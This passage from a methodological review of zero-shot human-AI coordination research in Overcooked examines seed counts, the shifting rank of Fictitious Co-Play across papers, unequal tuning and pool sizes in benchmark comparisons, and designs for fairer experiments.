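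Ten runs may still be too few for a typical Overcooked paper. Agarwal and colleagues' overall score combined many Atari games, so ten runs of each gave them far more data than ten runs in one kitchen would. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals often miss the true value when there are few seeds. It recommends at least 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment, which it estimates would take 20 to 50 times as much computing. The two recommendations concern different algorithms, tasks and ways of combining scores, so they conflict less than they seem to. Ten runs are a reasonable minimum for detecting large differences, but ranking methods with similar scores requires many more.

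*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) proposed a standard for cooperative multi-agent learning and checked 75 papers in its main group against its recommendations. Of these, 53 gave the number of independent runs, 49 gave some measure of spread and only one used a statistical test. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, uses five seeds and 95 per cent stratified bootstrap intervals. It also keeps a separate set of partners for choosing each method's settings. If researchers tried dozens of settings on the final test partners and kept the best, they would favour settings that happened to suit those partners, and the error bars would not show this bias.

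Without training anything extra, experimenters could publish the score of every cooperator with every test partner, with several episodes for each pairing. Readers could then estimate the terms of the variance model themselves. *Memory or a Clock?* estimates such terms for seeds and maps, then uses them to calculate how precise other designs would be. After a small pilot, a zero-shot coordination researcher could use the same method to decide whether to use the next week of computing for more cooperators or more test partners.

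## Whether methods are compared on equal terms

When one method beats another by more than luck would explain, the lead may still come from more partners, longer training or better-chosen settings rather than from the method itself. FCP is a useful test case because researchers have used it as a baseline since 2021, and it has ranked anywhere from first to last.

### FCP's changing rank

The table covers FCP in six papers. The COLE entry comes from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the original COLE paper. V-MPO and PPO are algorithms for adjusting a network's weights in response to reward.

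| Experiment | FCP's pool | Algorithm and cooperator's training | Kitchens | FCP's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 32 runs, 96 policies | V-MPO, 1 billion steps | Five classic | First of four |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 runs, 30 policies | PPO, 11 million steps | Five classic | Behind MEP in all five |
| Li and colleagues, COLE | Not given | PPO, steps not given | Five classic | First or third of five on average |
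| Wang and colleagues | 12, 24 or 36 runs or policies | PPO, 50 to 100 million steps | Nine | Most often third of seven |
| Teiletche and colleagues | 4 runs, 12 policies | PPO, same steps as all rivals but CoMeDi | One, plus three other games | Fourth of five in Overcooked |
| Kang and colleagues | 10 runs, 30 policies | – | Five classic | Behind SBC in all five |

One reason for the change is that FCP was later compared with better methods. In 2021 it was compared with self-play, population play and a cooperator trained with a model of human play, none of which had a frozen pool of varied partners. Many later methods kept FCP's two stages and were designed to improve the pool, so FCP could fall in the rankings without getting any worse. Its lead over plain self-play has been steadier. FCP beat self-play in four of the five kitchens in the COLE comparison, and self-play came last in 22 of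 ZSC-Eval's 27 comparisons.

Later papers also trained FCP with smaller pools. In the original experiments, FCP made 8.4 deliveries a game with the human proxy when its pool came from four training runs, 10.6 with 32 runs and 10.8 with 128. Teiletche and colleagues used only four runs, and two other papers in the table used ten, so all three probably tested FCP below the pool size at which its score levels off.

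Strouse and colleagues' original cooperator also trained for about 90 times as many steps as Zhao and colleagues' version, although the counts aren't directly comparable because the original agents learned from images and used a different algorithm. It may matter more that the original cooperator could remember earlier moments in a game, while the network that Zhao and colleagues describe has no memory. The lack of memory handicaps every method with a varied pool of partners, but it could hurt most where the pool contains many conventions to tell apart.

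A method's ranking can depend on the game. In Teiletche and colleagues' experiments, FCP narrowly ranked second of five methods on worst-case reward in foraging and predator-prey, but it scored zero and tied for last in the landmark game and Overcooked.

### A lower rank with a higher score

The COLE comparison shows how FCP can lose its place without playing any worse. Li and colleagues tested two versions of COLE. One practised only with partners from its population, and the other spent a quarter of its training in self-play. Each version took its turn in a group with four other agents, and every agent's score was its average reward with the rest of the group. PBT, or population-based training, is a form of population play. These are the averages over the five classic kitchens:

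| COLE version in the group | Self-play | PBT | FCP | MEP | COLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 99.1 | 116.0 | 125.8 | 118.0 | 121.6 |
| One-quarter self-play | 106.9 | 132.9 | 126.4 | 123.2 | 150.0 |

FCP ranks first in the top row and third in the bottom row, although its score rises slightly. COLE improves, and PBT gains 17 points because it works much better with the second version of COLE. In Coordination Ring, replacing that one partner raises PBT's score from 107 to 159, moving it from 36 points behind FCP to 15 points ahead.

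### How much tuning each method gets

Zhao and colleagues gave FCP a larger pool than their own method, with ten training runs against five for MEP. They had tried FCP with both sizes, and it scored better with the larger pool. This makes MEP's lead more convincing, but they didn't test FCP at its original size of 32. Their experiment shows that MEP needs fewer partners than FCP, but it doesn't show whether MEP would still win if both had large pools. ZSC-Eval, which gave both methods the same pool sizes, suggests that MEP's advantage isn't confined to small pools.

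The number of settings tried also differed between methods. Zhao and colleagues report eight values for the weight on MEP's diversity bonus, three values of a discount setting for TrajeDi and two pool sizes for FCP. They also used a larger weight for MEP in Forced Coordination than in the other kitchens. Trying more settings makes it more likely that one happens to suit the test. However, for the eight weights they report only the pool's variety and training reward, not scores with the human proxy, so the search may not have given MEP this advantage.

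Their human study also compared methods on unequal terms. They recruited people to play with MEP, FCP and TrajeDi, but took the self-play and PBT scores from Carroll and colleagues' earlier study. The comparison is reasonable because the procedure was the same and each person played with only one agent, but differences between the two groups of people could have affected the results.

Each paper in the table that introduces a method ranks that method first in its main comparison. This can happen without any bias in the experiments, because researchers know their own method best and are less likely to publish one that loses. ZSC-Eval introduces no training method, which makes its rankings especially useful. Three of its authors had also worked on COLE, yet COLE's most common rank was sixth of seven.

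### Equal memory or equal pool size

Hui and colleagues first compared ScaPT with TrajeDi and MEP under a memory limit, which gave ScaPT pools of five and eight partners in Hanabi while TrajeDi and MEP had only one partner each. They also ran all three methods with equal pools on ScaPT's shared network. In two-player Hanabi, ScaPT then scored 15.95 with outside partners and MEP scored 15.64. The gap of 0.31 is about a tenth of the error on either score, so the equal-pool comparison gives no reason to prefer ScaPT's way of making partners differ.

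The memory-limited comparison disadvantages MEP and TrajeDi more than the pool sizes suggest, because with a single partner both methods lose most of what distinguishes them from ordinary training. MEP rewards variety in the pool's average behaviour, which in this case is the one partner's own behaviour. The bonus can still make that partner less predictable, but it can't make it differ from other partners. MEP also prioritises difficult partners, which has no effect when there is only one. TrajeDi has the same problem because it rewards differences between policies.

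Hui and colleagues can reply that it is legitimate to compare methods by performance per unit of memory. A researcher with one server needs to know which method works best on it, and ScaPT saves memory by sharing most of the network among partners. If each partner's own module were a tenth of a full network, eight partners would need the parameters of only 1.7 networks instead of eight. Moving MEP onto the shared design gives it ScaPT's main engineering idea, so a near-tie at equal size doesn't make ScaPT worthless.

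The memory-limited test is useful for comparing complete systems on the same machine, and the equal-size test is useful for comparing ways of making partners differ. Neither shows whether sharing a network makes the partners worse. Testing that would require training MEP with eight separate networks on a larger machine and comparing it with MEP on the shared design.

### Methods that change inside a benchmark

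A benchmark can also change the methods it tests. Wang and colleagues describe several differences between their versions and the originals:

| Method | Original design | ZSC-Eval version |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | Finds difficult partners with the Shapley value | Ranks partners by reward, to save time |
| E3T | Predicts the partner's next move | Has no prediction module |
| TrajeDi | Trains the pool and cooperator together | Trains the pool first, and estimates its diversity from a sample |
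| MEP | Strongly favours difficult partners (β = 3) | Favours them less (β = 0.5) |

The Shapley value divides credit within a group by measuring how much each member adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the group could form. COLE uses it to estimate how well each partner cooperates, so that the cooperator can practise more with those that cooperate badly. The calculation is slow, even though COLE samples only some of the possible orders.

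Li and colleagues tested a similar change by running COLE with the Shapley value and with a simpler reward-based score. With the human proxy, the Shapley version averaged 110 points across the five classic kitchens, and the simpler version averaged 94. The Shapley version's lead was largest in Coordination Ring (129 against 98), and it scored nearly twice as much in Forced Coordination (46 against 24). The simpler version did slightly better in Asymmetric Advantages. ZSC-Eval may therefore understate what the full version of COLE can do. But the COLE agents in ZSC-Eval trained for 50 to 150 million steps, compared with about 29 to 38 million under the settings Li and colleagues list, so they may have been better in other ways.

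Wang and colleagues say they removed E3T's prediction module to make the comparison fair. The other methods don't have one, so removing it helps to isolate the effect of E3T's unusual practice partner, a copy of the cooperator that sometimes acts at random. But anyone who adopted E3T would use all of it. As with ScaPT, it is reasonable to test either one idea or the complete method, but the label should show which version was tested, and "E3T without prediction" would be clearer than "E3T".

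HSP, by contrast, may have had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues built ZSC-Eval on its code and kept most of its settings. Those settings may also suit the other methods, but HSP's designers chose them for HSP.

### Who comes first in ZSC-Eval

The table converts ZSC-Eval's published rank percentages into counts over its 27 combinations of kitchen and pool size.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth | Seventh | Mean rank |
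|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 13 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| MEP | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| FCP | 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| TrajeDi | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.9 |
| E3T | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 4.6 |
| COLE | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Self-play | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 6.5 |

HSP ranks first in 48 per cent of the comparisons and MEP in 30 per cent. Their records are closer when second places are included, with HSP in the top two 19 times and MEP 18 times. A count of ranks also leaves out the margins, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

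The 27 comparisons are closer to nine independent tests, because the three in each kitchen use the same test partners. Self-play and E3T also have no pool to vary, so their scores presumably stay the same in all three. A method that happens to suit one kitchen's partners could therefore win three times.

HSP's lead over MEP is also the one most likely to depend on the choice of test partners. HSP's pool adds partners with private preferences to MEP's, and the test partners have private preferences too. Wang and colleagues choose the test partners by a different rule and limit their preferences more tightly, but the test partners and HSP's added training partners still come from closely related procedures.

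MEP also beat HSP when the test partners were self-play agents, so it seems that HSP and MEP are the two strongest methods in this benchmark and that their order depends on the test partners.

### Methods without a pool

Methods that need no partner pool are a useful control. If one of them does as well as FCP, FCP's partners weren't necessary for that result, regardless of how many there were.

ZSC-Eval's football drill comes close to such a test. E3T improved BR-Prox over self-play by about four-fifths as much as FCP and MEP did with pools of nine. The pattern in goals per game was nearly the same, with 0.09 for self-play, 0.31 for E3T and 0.38 for both FCP and MEP. The exact fraction is uncertain because there were only three training seeds, but much of the benefit here seems to come from no longer relying on a perfectly predictable partner.

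In the football drill, Wang and colleagues tried four values of the setting that controls how often E3T's practice partner acts at random, and used the one with the highest BR-Prox. The scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.66 and their intervals overlapped, so the choice gave E3T at most a small advantage in this comparison.

Pools also take a long time to train. Yan and colleagues report that MEP took more than 15 hours, while self-play took less than one. Li and colleagues needed one to two days to train COLE for a single kitchen on a machine with two graphics processors. Training times from different machines aren't comparable, but the number of training steps allows a rough comparison.

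ZSC-Eval's self-play agents trained for 10 million steps in Overcooked. If each partner in an FCP pool trained for as long, a pool of 36 runs would take 360 million steps and its cooperator another 100 million, 46 times as much as self-play in total. If the 36 partners were 12 runs with three checkpoints each, the total would be 22 times as much. Training self-play for longer probably wouldn't close the gap, because the agent would still train only with partners that share its conventions. E3T might benefit more from the extra steps, so a fair test of pools should train E3T for longer too.

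CEC also replaces the pool, by training in varied kitchens, but CECP did even better by adding partners. Pool-free methods therefore don't show that partners are useless, but they are a stronger baseline than self-play for judging whether a pool is worth training.

### A fairer comparison

A fair experiment would test every method at several pool sizes, in several kitchens and with several kinds of test partner. It could compare FCP, MEP and HSP with pools of 4, 12 and 36 training runs, all with the same number of checkpoints, and include self-play and the complete version of E3T as controls. A useful range of kitchens would be Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit, one with several recipes and one that requires a signal.

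Equal training can mean two things, and both are worth testing. One version gives every cooperator the same number of steps, which suits someone who already has a pool. The other gives every method the same total, including the cost of making the partners. With 400 million steps in total and 10 million for each partner, the budget would divide like this:

| Partner runs | Steps spent on partners | Steps left for the cooperator |
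|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 million |
| 4 | 40 million | 360 million |
| 12 | 120 million | 280 million |
| 36 | 360 million | 40 million |

A pool of 36 might win under the first rule and lose under the second, because the second rule leaves the pool's cooperator only a tenth of the steps that a pool-free method gets. The experimenter should also give each method the same number of tuning attempts and use separate partners for tuning and the final test.

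The test partners should include self-play agents from new seeds, scripted cooks, agents with private preferences and a model of human play. Each kind resembles some method's training pool, so the experimenter should report the four results separately. If HSP led only with the agents that have private preferences and FCP led only with the self-play agents, each probably led because it had trained with similar partners. Leading with all four kinds would be much stronger evidence that a method coordinates well with new partners in general.

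Publishing each cooperator's score with each partner would help readers estimate error. It would also let them drop partners that resemble a method's pool, merge near-duplicates, or use the worst case instead of the average. In the COLE comparison, these scores would show how much of PBT's gain came from the one partner that changed.

The full design would take a lot of compute, but a smaller version could settle whether MEP still beats FCP when both have large pools. It would train cooperators with both methods in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, using pools of 5 and 32 runs, and repeat each combination ten times with new pools. That requires 80 cooperators at 100 million steps each and 1,480 partners at 11 million steps each. The total is about 24 billion steps, less than the 32 billion used for the original 32-agent FCP pool. If MEP's lead disappeared with 32 runs, its advantage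 would be that it needs fewer partners. If the lead remained, pool size alone could not explain it.
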